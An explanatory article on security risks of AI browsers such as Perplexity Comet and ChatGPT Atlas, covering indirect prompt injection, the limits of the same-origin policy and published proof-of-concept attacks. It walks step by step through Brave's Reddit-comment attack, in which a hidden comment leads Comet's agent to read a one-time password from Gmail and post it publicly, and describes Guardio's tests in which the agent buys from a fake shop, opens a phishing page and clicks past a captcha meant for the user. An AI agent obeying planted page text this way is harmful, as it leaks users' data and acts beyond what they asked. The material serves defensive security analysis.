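# Security risks of AI web browsers such as Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

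## What an AI browser is and what it can reach

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser with an add-on, in which a language model reads web pages and answers questions or acts for the user. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take in text, and often images, and reply with text. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas, from OpenAI, are two of the best-known AI browsers. Both came out in 2025.

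An ordinary browser fetches and displays pages, and the user decides what to believe and where to click. In an AI browser, a model takes over some of those decisions. It reads the same pages, including text written by strangers, and may do so while the user is logged in to email, shopping and bank accounts. Most security problems specific to AI browsers come from this combination of untrusted text and account access.

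### Three levels of access

Suppose a woman needs a train to a friend's wedding. She opens the railway's timetable and asks the assistant in the side panel which trains arrive before noon. The assistant reads that one page and answers. Atlas could do this without setup because its chat panel automatically received the content of the page beside it, as Willison (2025) noted on launch day in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. If someone has tampered with the timetable page, the usual harm is a wrong answer, and she still has to act on it herself.

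Next she asks for a train that fits the invitation in her inbox and the free hours in her calendar. To answer, the assistant has to read several tabs, or a mail and calendar account that she has connected to it. It still only answers, but the same model now receives her private correspondence together with text written by strangers, and anyone who knows her address can add to that text by emailing her. An attacker who can influence the model at this point has private data to steal, but still needs a way to get it out.

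Then she tells the assistant to buy the ticket. The browser agent, the part of the browser that takes actions, opens the booking page, fills in the form and pays. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* described such actions as critical to Perplexity's pitch at launch, and said the assistant in Comet's sidebar could send an email or buy a product. Atlas has an equivalent setting, which OpenAI called agent mode. A deception that would have produced a bad summary on the timetable page can now produce a payment or a sent message.

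A browser's name doesn't reliably show whether it has only an AI interface or also an agent. In July 2025, Domus' *What are AI browsers, making "old" browsers useless* (2025) separated traditional browsers with an AI interface attached, such as Edge with Copilot or Chrome with Gemini, from agents. By November 2026, Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents* (2026), a consumer guide, listed an agent called Browse with Copilot that runs inside Edge. A user's exposure depends on what they have connected and switched on.

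### The browser agent's cycle

A browser agent works in a loop, and that loop explains most of the attacks on it. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how the loop works, drawing on a year of running such an agent. Vardanyan founded the company behind that agent and argues for its style of design, so his recommendations need more caution than his description. The description is roughly as follows.

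1. The user makes a request, such as buying a ticket for the 9.40 train.
2. The browser sends the model that request together with a picture of the current page, a text version of it, or both.
3. The model chooses an action from a fixed set: click, type, scroll, open an address.
4. The browser carries out the action.
5. The browser sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next action, and so on until the task ends.

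The text version usually comes from the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. Vardanyan gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes up more than 100 lines of the page's code but only two entries in the accessibility tree. One of those entries identifies the text box as element 39, so the model only has to specify that number and the words to enter. With a screenshot, the model must work out where on the image to click. Some systems draw numbered boxes over the buttons to help, but this stops working when a page has hundreds of them.

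OpenAI did not disclose which method Atlas used. When Vardanyan tested it in October 2025, it spent minutes failing to pick a date from a small calendar, which he took as a sign that it worked from screenshots. The method can affect security because the model's input may differ from what the user sees. For example, white text on a white background is invisible to the user but still appears as ordinary text in an accessibility tree.

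The agent also needs a record of what it has done so far. Some systems send the model every earlier page and result, while others compress these into a short history. Either way, text the model read on one site can affect what it does several steps later on another.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. A harmless example would be a recipe site whose owner adds a line in very pale type asking any AI assistant to recommend pineapple. A visitor who asks for a summary of the lentil soup recipe would then get one that suggests pineapple.

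In such a case, the attacker's text reaches the assistant only through the user's innocent request, at step 2 of the cycle or at any later return to step 5. The model then receives the user's words and the page's words as a single input, and current models have no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the user's authority.

OpenAI's launch post of 21 October 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, warned that hidden instructions in a web page or email could override the agent's intended behaviour and lead to theft of data from sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of attack testing but said its safeguards "will not stop every attack". The browser company Brave also demonstrated the technique against Comet in 2025.

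### What the browser holds

How much damage a misled agent can do depends largely on what the browser already has in it.

The most valuable thing an AI browser can reach is the user's logged-in session. When a user enters her password, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. While the cookie is valid, the site treats the browser as the user and does not ask for the password again. An agent working in her tabs uses the same cookies, so her bank or webmail provider treats its clicks as hers. The same-origin policy, which keeps one website's scripts out of another's pages, does not stop an agent that can open both sites just as she can. Amazon objected to the lack of distinction between agent and user when it sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. According to Newsmax's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025),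 which carried a Reuters report, Amazon accused Perplexity of deliberately configuring Comet so that the agent did not identify itself in the store.

Perplexity said at the time that users' credentials stay on their own devices and never go to its servers. That gives some protection against a break-in at Perplexity, but little against a misled agent, which doesn't need the password while the session is open. In the later iPhone version, however, the agent runs in a cloud browser, and the app sends that browser the user's cookies if she gives permission, Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet* reported in March 2026. Someone who obtains a valid session cookie can often use the account without the password, which is why OpenAI later told departing Atlas users, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, to handle cookie and session files as sensitive data.

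Atlas let users start the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their sessions. This reduces what an attacker can gain but makes the agent less useful. For example, it cannot use the discount card stored in the traveller's railway account. Saved passwords and browsing history are stored separately from sessions, and a new AI browser can start with both. OpenAI's *Setting up the Atlas browser* showed users how to import them from Chrome.

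Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, and many can read and change every page the user visits. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes such permissions as quite standard, so a request for them is unlikely to make a user suspicious. Kaspersky sells security software, but it has repeatedly reported malicious extensions in Google's official Chrome Web Store. Comet accepts Chrome extensions on desktop, but its iPhone version does not accept third-party extensions for security reasons, according to Punto Informatico.

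Chat history and stored memory are newer kinds of browser data. A user's past conversations with an assistant may contain health questions, drafts or work documents. Atlas could also save details from visited sites for ChatGPT to use later, which OpenAI called browser memories. This feature was optional, and users could block ChatGPT from seeing particular sites. An attacker might want to read this stored data or plant something in it that will influence later sessions. OpenAI warned in *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* that deleting all chats left browser memories and cookies in place.

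### The products and their dates

AI was first added to existing browsers. Kaspersky dates the early side panels, Copilot in Edge and Brave's Leo, to 2023 and 2024. They summarised pages and answered questions. Google had Gemini in Chrome by July 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models operate a computer. It later released Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the user's existing sessions. Vardanyan discussed that extension and its remaining vulnerability to prompt injection in 2025.

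Perplexity built Comet as a separate browser on Chromium, the open-source code that also underlies Chrome and Edge. PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* reports that the company released it on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and to some people on a waiting list, then made it free to everyone on 2 October. An Android version followed in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). The iPhone version came in March 2026, and in April Shrivastava's *Perplexity's Comet browser arrives on Apple iPad with multi-window feature* reported the iPad release.

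OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025 for macOS only, with agent mode in preview for its Plus, Pro and Business customers. OpenAI prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other applications on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent would pause to make sure the user was watching. On other sites, users could choose whether to supervise it. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described a "take control" button and a red "stop" button, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "You can watch it or you don't have to." OpenAI's launch post, published the same day, advised users to monitor the agent to reduce their risk.

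### The closure of Atlas

Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI announced its end on 9 July 2026 and closed it on 9 August, before it had reached Windows or phones. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, James Sun of OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers had proved much harder than building the features into the browser they already used, and that developing a whole browser did not play to the company's strengths, its models and agents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, interpreted the closure as part of OpenAI's merging of several products into one desktop application. Neither account gives security as a reason, so the closure is weak evidence that OpenAI judged the risks of Atlas unmanageable.

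Atlas's functions moved to three places. The ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files. A second browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents complete tasks remotely. For Chrome users, an extension puts ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a side panel. Findings about Atlas from 2025 therefore concern a product that no longer exists, and any particular flaw may not have carried over to its replacements. Agents still act through a browser, however, and according to OpenAI's closure notice they can now download files, which the launch version of Atlas did not allow.

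Some Atlas data may also have remained after the browser was retired. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the program deletes their browser memories or cookies.

### Comet in late 2026

Perplexity still develops Comet. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, reported a new iPhone version on 20 October 2026. It is less clear who can use Comet's agent. A month earlier, Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, wrote that Perplexity now required "Computer credits" for browser control, which annoyed paying subscribers. In November, however, Quick Online Tips listed Comet as a free browser with a free agent. If Cubbins is right, fewer people may now use the agent.

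Perplexity's agent remains on Amazon for now. A federal judge barred it in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. The judges held that users had "accessed" Amazon's platform through the agent and that Perplexity had not, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The ruling concerns a computer-hacking statute and does not settle whether the agent is safe. Later that month, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

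In a proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026, two Californian users allege that extensions bundled with Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history and without their opening the assistant (IBTimes UK, *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*). A full address can contain search terms, so it may reveal much more than the site's name. No court has yet tested these allegations. Perplexity told reporters that it was reviewing the complaint and would respond in court (CNA, *Perplexity AI's Comet collects browsing data after users try to restrict access*).

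## Why ordinary browser protections do not stop a misled agent

Almost every web page includes scripts, small programs that run inside the browser. A stranger may have written a script that runs while the user's bank account may be open in another tab. Two protections keep such a script away from the account, and *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes them as the basis of browser security. The sandbox prevents a page's code from reaching the files and programs on the user's computer. The same-origin policy keeps one site's scripts out of another site's pages.

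AI browsers keep both protections, which still work against hostile scripts. But a browser agent can read one site and write on another without any script crossing between them.

### What the same-origin policy checks

The policy sorts web pages by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of a scheme, a host and a port. The scheme is the first part of an address, such as http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the server's name. The port is a number that identifies one service on that server; when an address doesn't give one, the browser assumes 80 for http and 443 for https. The rest of the address, which identifies a particular page, is not part of the origin.

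A script may read another page's data only if the two pages' origins match in scheme, host and port. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a set of addresses on example.com. In a similar example, scripts on four pages try to read `http://www.example.com/account`, whose origin is (http, www.example.com, 80).

| Page the script runs on | Difference from the page it tries to read | Result |
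|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/help` | Only the last part of the address, which does not count | Allowed |
| `https://www.example.com/account` | The scheme is https, so the port is 443 | Denied |
| `http://example.com/account` | The host lacks "www" | Denied |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/account` | The port is 8080 | Denied |

Only the first passes. The other three probably belong to the same organisation, but the browser cannot safely assume so. If it ignored the scheme, someone tampering with an unencrypted connection could alter the http version of a site and use it to read the https version. Barth points out that if it ignored the first part of the host name, a student's page on a university's main server could read the marks on the university's grading server.

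The same-origin policy lets a page show another site in an iframe, load its images, and send requests to it, but the page generally cannot read the responses. Barth explains that browsers have to allow these requests because blocking them would also block ordinary links.

Barth also separates content that carries its site's authority from content that carries none. A script can use everything its origin can use, while a picture can only be displayed. Many websites therefore publish strangers' material only in forms that carry no authority. In 2011 Barth warned designers of new browser features against giving content authority without regard to its type, since this could make existing sites unsafe. An AI browser comes close to doing this, because a comment under a news article or a paragraph in a PDF can trigger an action if the model treats it as an instruction.

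### Two attacks that work around the policy

Web developers have dealt for decades with attacks that exploit what the same-origin policy allows. In cross-site scripting, the attacker gets a script into a page on a site the victim uses. For example, if a forum displays comments without removing code from them, the attacker can post a comment with a script in it. The browser of everyone who opens the thread then runs that script as part of the forum. Because the origins match, the browser lets the script read whatever the forum shows that reader, and the script can then send it to the attacker. It can't read the reader's webmail, because that has a different origin.

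Cross-site request forgery relies on a web page's freedom to send requests to other sites. Suppose a user is logged in to a shop and opens an attacker's page in another tab. That page sends the shop a request to change her delivery address, her browser adds the shop's cookie, and the shop treats the request as hers. The attacker cannot see the shop's reply, but doesn't need to if the parcel goes to the new address. One defence is a request header, which Barth's standard also defines, that names the origin that caused the request, so the shop can refuse requests that began on another site's page.

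Both attacks depend on a mistake by the site under attack, and its developers can correct it.

### How an agent carries text between sites

Suppose a user has an insurance account on site A, belongs to a gardening forum on site B, and uses the same agent on both.

1. She asks the agent to check a claim on site A. The browser sends the model the text of the page, including her policy number.
2. That text stays in the agent's history.
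3. She opens site B and asks the agent to answer a question about roses. An attacker has posted in the same thread, with an instruction to include details from the user's earlier pages.
4. If the model follows the instruction, the agent types the policy number into the reply box and submits it.
5. The forum publishes the reply, and the attacker reads it there.

The browser read the insurance page for the agent at the user's request, and the agent later typed some text into a form. Neither action triggered the same-origin check, because no script on the forum tried to read the insurance page. Unlike cross-site scripting, where the attacker must first get code into the site that holds the data, this attack can work even if the insurance site has no security flaw. Wang and colleagues describe the planted text as a kind of script for the agent.

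The same-origin policy was not designed to stop a user from copying text between sites. A user who copies a flight number from an email into a calendar knows what she is moving and where. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish manual transfers, which the user authorises, from automated ones, which software makes without her involvement. An agent's transfers are automated, but the browser's existing check treats them the same as the user's own typing.

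An agent can leak data between sites even without an attacker. If a page contains an iframe from another site and the user asks the agent to summarise everything on the page and put the summary in a text box, the agent may copy private text from the iframe into a form that belongs to the outer page. Wang and colleagues tested five AI browsers in 2026 and found unauthorised transfers both with and without an attack.

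An agent can also forge actions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a malicious page could use it to fill in and submit a form on another site, whereas conventional request forgery would need a weakness in that site. Identifying the origin of the request would be of little use here, because the agent can open the other site's own page and submit the form there.

They conclude that, where an agent has this kind of access, the same-origin policy, a fixed rule, is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Chaikin and Sahib had made much the same point in *Agentic Browser Security*, written for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and published on 20 August 2025. They called the policy "effectively useless" once an assistant follows instructions from a page. That is slightly overstated, because the policy still blocks scripts and some AI browsers give their assistants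 too little access for this attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that several could not read iframes or could not act on pages at all. But the description is fair for an agent that can open the user's mailbox and also read a stranger's comment.

### The confused deputy

In computer science, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a customer entered the name of the billing file, the request to write to it came from the compiler, which had permission,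 so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler had permission to access that file and the customer did not, but the compiler had no way to detect that it was using its own permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy concluded that systems need capabilities, which combine the name of an object with permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply permission along with the file name, and had none.

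A browser agent can become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf. The author of a forum post cannot open a reader's mailbox, but the reader's agent can, because it works within the reader's logged-in session. If instructions in the post lead the agent to open the mailbox, the mail provider has no reason to refuse, since the session authorizes whatever the agent does, regardless of who suggested it. Cross-site request forgery misuses the browser's authority in a similar way, but it gives the attacker only the particular requests that a careless site accepts, whereas an agent will try to carry out almost anything that someone can describe in a sentence.

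### Willison's three ingredients

The programmer and writer Simon Willison set out when a confused agent can leak data. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, the danger comes from combining three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have supplied
- a way to communicate with the outside, through which the data can leave

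Comet came out about three weeks later with all of them. Logged-in accounts supply the private data, and the open web supplies the untrusted content. A single feature, such as an inbox, may supply both. Willison counts any web request as a way to send data out, even one that loads an image. He also counts a link that the user might click, since an address can contain stolen text.

In principle, removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Slack. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for a chatbot, which can manage without loading images from unknown servers. A browser has to open addresses and submit forms, so its developer can block far less. Atlas's logged-out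 mode addressed the first ingredient instead.

The scheme protects against data theft and little else. A web page can still cause harm by tricking an agent into buying the wrong ticket or deleting a folder, because neither action sends private data to the attacker.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Preventing an agent from sending data out does not stop it from confusing untrusted text with trusted instructions. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Developers have largely solved SQL injection, but on 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued against expecting a similar solution for prompt injection.

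Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A clinic's website might ask for a surname and paste the answer into a command to find that patient's record. If someone types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and return every record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the blank as a value and never runs it, however cleverly the attacker writes it.

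A language model has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a model takes in its whole input as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and only predicts the next token. The paper gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model may obey, because nothing in the model marks the CV as only material to assess.

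Developers try to add the missing distinction between the user's instructions and outside text by training models to give the instructions priority, putting markers around the outside text, or running detectors over it. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but sees a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but they can only make a model's confusion less likely and limit its consequences.

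Brave's researchers proposed in August that AI browsers should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents. Willison (2025) replied within days that nobody had shown a convincing way to do this in nearly three years, and he expected that an agentic browser extension could not be built safely at all. David C also bases his argument on how current models handle text, but claims only that a complete fix may never come. An imperfect defence could still be good enough for low-stakes tasks, but it is much less reassuring for a bank account, because an attacker can reword an instruction and try again. Willison considers a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

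David C advises developers to assume that an attacker might control every tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary program code. He also repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. In the gardening example, an agent that had read the attacker's post could do only what the attacker could do, so it could not get into the insurance account. But the rule would also stop the agent from using the user's calendar to answer a stranger's email, which is the kind of task people want an AI browser for.

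### Four trust zones

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 13 January 2026, describes in more detail the points at which AI browsers let data pass where it should not. It draws on assessments of several AI browsers but does not name them, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Its results therefore cannot be attributed to Comet or Atlas.

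Trail of Bits divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context contains the conversation and the agent's working record. Third-party servers run the model, so whatever enters the chat context may leave the user's computer. The browsing origins are the websites the user uses, each a zone of its own. The external network is everything else, including attacker-controlled pages. Trail of Bits then sorts violations into four kinds by the direction in which data moves.

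| Violation | Data moves from | Data moves to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | The agent reads a web page or PDF that contains an attacker's text |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origins | Chat context, and often third-party servers | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to a site or adds to her browsing history |
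| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context | External network | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

Each of these flows can occur in normal use, but an attacker can do more harm by combining them. With INJECTION alone, Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding CTX_OUT let the researchers extract the chat's contents, and adding CTX_IN as well let them obtain data from a site where the user was logged in. Blocking the obvious ways to send data out did not prevent these leaks, because data can also leave through services that the browser allows.

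Those three correspond closely to Willison's ingredients. REV_CTX_IN covers some of what his scheme leaves out. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarize a page, and it opened a login link hidden in the page that silently signed her in to the attacker's account. Nothing had been stolen yet, but the attacker would have received anything she then entered thinking the account was hers.

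Trail of Bits compares the false answer to cross-site scripting and calls the theft from a logged-in site "functionally identical" to request forgery, because the agent automatically reuses the user's cookies. The second comparison understates the new attack, since a forged request normally lets the attacker act without seeing the reply, while an agent can read the reply and pass it on. The firm recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues have since built and tested one way to do this.

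The classification itself dates from 2026. Its main elements were public by the end of 2025, through Willison's article and Brave's demonstration against Comet.

### Conventional threats that remain

An AI browser does not remove the older dangers of browsing. Websites still have cross-site scripting and request forgery flaws that only their owners can fix. A fake bank page can still trick someone into entering their password. Malicious extensions and session cookie theft are as dangerous as before. Switching off the assistant does not reduce these threats, because none of them depends on a model.

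Browsers also still have flaws in their own code, and an agent can make these more dangerous. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 conference paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues, counts 295 published vulnerabilities in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025. On average, about every two months, at least one of them allowed an attacker to run code inside the process that displays a page. Chrome gives each site a separate process, so an attacker who takes over one usually needs a second flaw, a sandbox escape, to reach other sites.

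Lee and colleagues showed that an agent can make the second flaw unnecessary. The hijacked process sends a forged internal message to the agent, which already has permission to work across sites. They demonstrated this on open-source AI browsers and extensions, using an older version of Chromium with known flaws. They did not examine Comet or Atlas. Updates matter even more with this design, but Trail of Bits reported in January 2026 that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches.

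### Conventional and AI browser threats compared

The two kinds of threat differ most in their reach and in what a patch can do. When Brave reported its attack on Comet in July 2025, Perplexity issued a fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete the day after. Brave thought a later version had fixed the vulnerability, but then updated its published account to say that this fix had not fully worked either.

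It is less clear how much skill an attacker needs. Chaikin and Sahib stressed that plain language was enough to mislead an agent, which was true of Comet in mid-2025. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked several agents to do whatever a test page instructed. Atlas in agent mode complied but Comet refused, so a crude attempt may no longer work on every browser.

| Threat | Entry point | Skill needed | What the user must do | Reach | Does a patch close the hole? |
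|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | A flaw that lets a script into a site's pages | Finding the flaw and writing the script | Open the affected page | One origin | Yes, when the site's owner corrects it |
| Cross-site request forgery | A page that sends requests to a careless site | Knowing which requests that site accepts | Open the page while logged in to the other site | Certain actions on that site, usually without seeing the reply | Yes, when the site's owner corrects it |
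| Attack on the browser's code | A flaw in the browser | High; usually two flaws for access to other sites | Open a malicious page | Other sites and possibly the computer | Yes, once the user has the update |
| Indirect prompt injection, assistant only answers | Any text the model reads | Often plain language; more against a well-defended model | Ask a question about the page | False answers, and data theft if there is a way out | Only the particular route |
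| Indirect prompt injection, agent mode | Any text the model reads during a task | The same | Give the agent a task | Every account the agent can use, for reading and acting | Only the particular route; the model can still mistake content for instructions |

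## Demonstrations with instructions hidden in web content

Starting in August 2025, security researchers published a series of attacks on publicly available AI browsers. In most of them, the researchers planted text where a browser agent would read it during an ordinary task, then recorded what the agent did. Researchers call such a demonstration, run on their own accounts rather than on real victims, a proof of concept.

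A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible on a particular version of a product with particular settings, which gives the developer something to fix. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because researchers tend to publish the run that succeeded and may have reworded the hidden instructions many times before it did. It also doesn't show whether criminals use the attack.

Most of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Brave was developing its own browser agent, as Chaikin and Sahib wrote in their first report on Comet. Guardio sells protection against online scams. Zenity sells companies software for controlling AI agents, and it presented its results from the Black Hat security conference alongside news of $125 million in new investment (Zenity, 2026). LayerX, which Akamai has acquired, sells protection for AI browsers. These interests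 are a reason to be cautious about what the researchers say an attack "could" do, but only a weak reason to doubt what they recorded. The browser developers acknowledged or patched many of the flaws, and would have had little reason to do so if the attacks had not worked.

### The Reddit comment and the one-time password

Brave's attack on Comet, which Chaikin discovered in July 2025, is the best documented of the early cases. It ran as follows.

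1. A user opens a Reddit thread in Comet. One comment contains the attacker's instructions behind a spoiler tag, a Reddit feature that covers text until the reader clicks on it.
2. She clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. Comet sends part of the page to the model, including the covered comment.
4. The agent opens her Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
5. It opens a Perplexity login page, enters the address and requests a one-time password, a code that Perplexity sends by email.
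6. It opens Gmail, where she is already logged in, and reads the code.
7. It posts the email address and the code on Reddit, as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker reads the reply and uses the two items to log in to her Perplexity account. She does nothing after step 2.

The login page in step 5 had a slightly different address from the usual one, so the browser treated it as a different site, where she was not yet logged in and could request a new code. A code sent by email protects an account only if no one else can read the owner's mailbox, and here the agent could. Reddit had no security flaw, and the attacker needed only a Reddit account and somewhere to post.

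The user had asked only for a summary, but the assistant could also open pages and post replies, and her request did not limit what it could do. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep agent mode separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident, and independently check each proposed action against the user's request. Such a check could have caught this attack at step 4, since summarizing a Reddit thread doesn't require visiting the user's account settings. If the agent had had to ask for confirmation before posting anything, she would have had a chance to stop it at step 7.

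Brave also warned that such attacks could give access to bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. The demonstration reached only a mailbox and a Perplexity account, although access to a mailbox is often enough to reset the passwords of other accounts.

Fixing the flaw took longer than the first response suggested:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the attack to Perplexity |
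| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and introduces a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the attack |
| After publication | Brave finds that attacks of this kind still work and reports them again |

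Perplexity responded quickly, so the incomplete fixes don't look like neglect. Brave also missed the remaining problem in its own test on 13 August. Such fixes are hard to test because a tester can confirm that particular instructions no longer work but cannot try every other way of writing them.

### Screenshots, Fellou and Opera Neon

Brave's next report, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, dealt with text that was harder to see and a browser that needed less prompting. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person would probably miss them in the screenshot, but Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model with the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used text recognition software, but could not confirm this because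 its code is not public.

A filter that examines only a page's text would miss words inside an image, so Perplexity had a second kind of attack to defend against. Brave reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. Brave's timeline does not list a fix.

Fellou, a smaller AI browser, was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions but treated visible text as trusted. When a user asked the assistant to go to a page, the browser sent the page's content to the model, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary. An attacker's page could therefore redirect the agent as soon as the agent opened it. The user could have read the same words on the screen, but by then the agent might already be acting on them. Brave reported this flaw on 20 August and published it two months later, again without listing a fix.

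Brave initially withheld details of a prompt injection flaw in another browser on request. It later identified the browser as Opera Neon and released the details.

Chaikin and Sahib traced all these attacks to the mixing of users' requests with page content, and called the problem systemic. Finding such attacks in three browsers makes it unlikely that the Reddit attack exploited a flaw unique to Comet, and later researchers found similar flaws in products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Without those later findings, three browsers chosen by a competitor would be weak evidence for a claim about all AI browsers. The October report shows that page text could take control of the agent, but it describes no theft as complete as the one in the Reddit case.

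### Guardio's shopping and phishing tests

An agent can also fall for a scam intended for people. In August 2025, Guardio tested Comet on two scams that did not rely on hidden instructions, a fake shop and a phishing email, and then on a page that did.

In the shopping test from Guardio's *Scamlexity*, researchers used Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, to make a fake Walmart shop. They opened it in Comet, as if an advertisement or search result had led them there, and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In the worst runs, it put the watch in the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and placed the order without asking for confirmation.

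In other runs, Comet refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio said it ran the test several times but did not publish a count. The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025) reported that Comet stopped only occasionally, which suggests that it completed the purchase in most runs, but Guardio's own description doesn't establish a proportion. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reported that when a news outlet tried ordinary purchases, Comet filled the basket but would not enter personal information or payment details. This is consistent with Guardio's tests, where Comet also sometimes stopped at the checkout. Together, the results support the claim that Comet could give card details to a fake shop, but not that it usually did.

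Comet included Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns users about known dangerous sites, but the service did not block the shop. This is weak evidence of the service's quality, because the researchers had only just created the site.

The phishing test is more convincing on this point because it used a real phishing page that Safe Browsing had still not flagged after several days online. Guardio emailed a link to the page from a new ProtonMail address, posing as a Wells Fargo investment manager. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form.

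The scam still required the user to type in her password, but she had missed most of the usual warnings because she had not seen the sender's address or checked the link before the login page opened. Guardio argued that the page seemed trustworthy because her own assistant had presented it as part of her to-do list. This is plausible, but the test did not measure how many people would have typed in their passwords.

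Guardio's remaining test used indirect prompt injection. A message that appeared to come from a doctor's office included a link to blood test results. The linked page displayed a captcha, a check meant to tell people from programs, which Comet should have left to the user. Hidden text presented a button as a way for the agent to get past the check. The agent clicked it, and the browser downloaded a harmless file.

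Guardio pointed out that a criminal could have supplied malware instead, though malware normally has to run before it can do damage, and the demonstration stopped at the download. The demonstration did show that an agent could take a step reserved for the user if the step seemed to help with her task.

Comet was still vulnerable to scams in March 2026, when Guardio led it into a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting the agent's reasoning about its own actions, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*. Guardio had predicted in 2025 that scammers would refine their pages against the same AI model their victims used. A scam that works on one copy of the agent could then work on many of its users, whereas people differ in what they notice.

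### The calendar invitation

Brave's attack reached accounts inside the browser. In March 2026, Zenity publicly showed that attacks on Comet could also reach files on the user's computer and passwords stored in the password manager 1Password. Zenity had reported both problems to Perplexity in late 2025.

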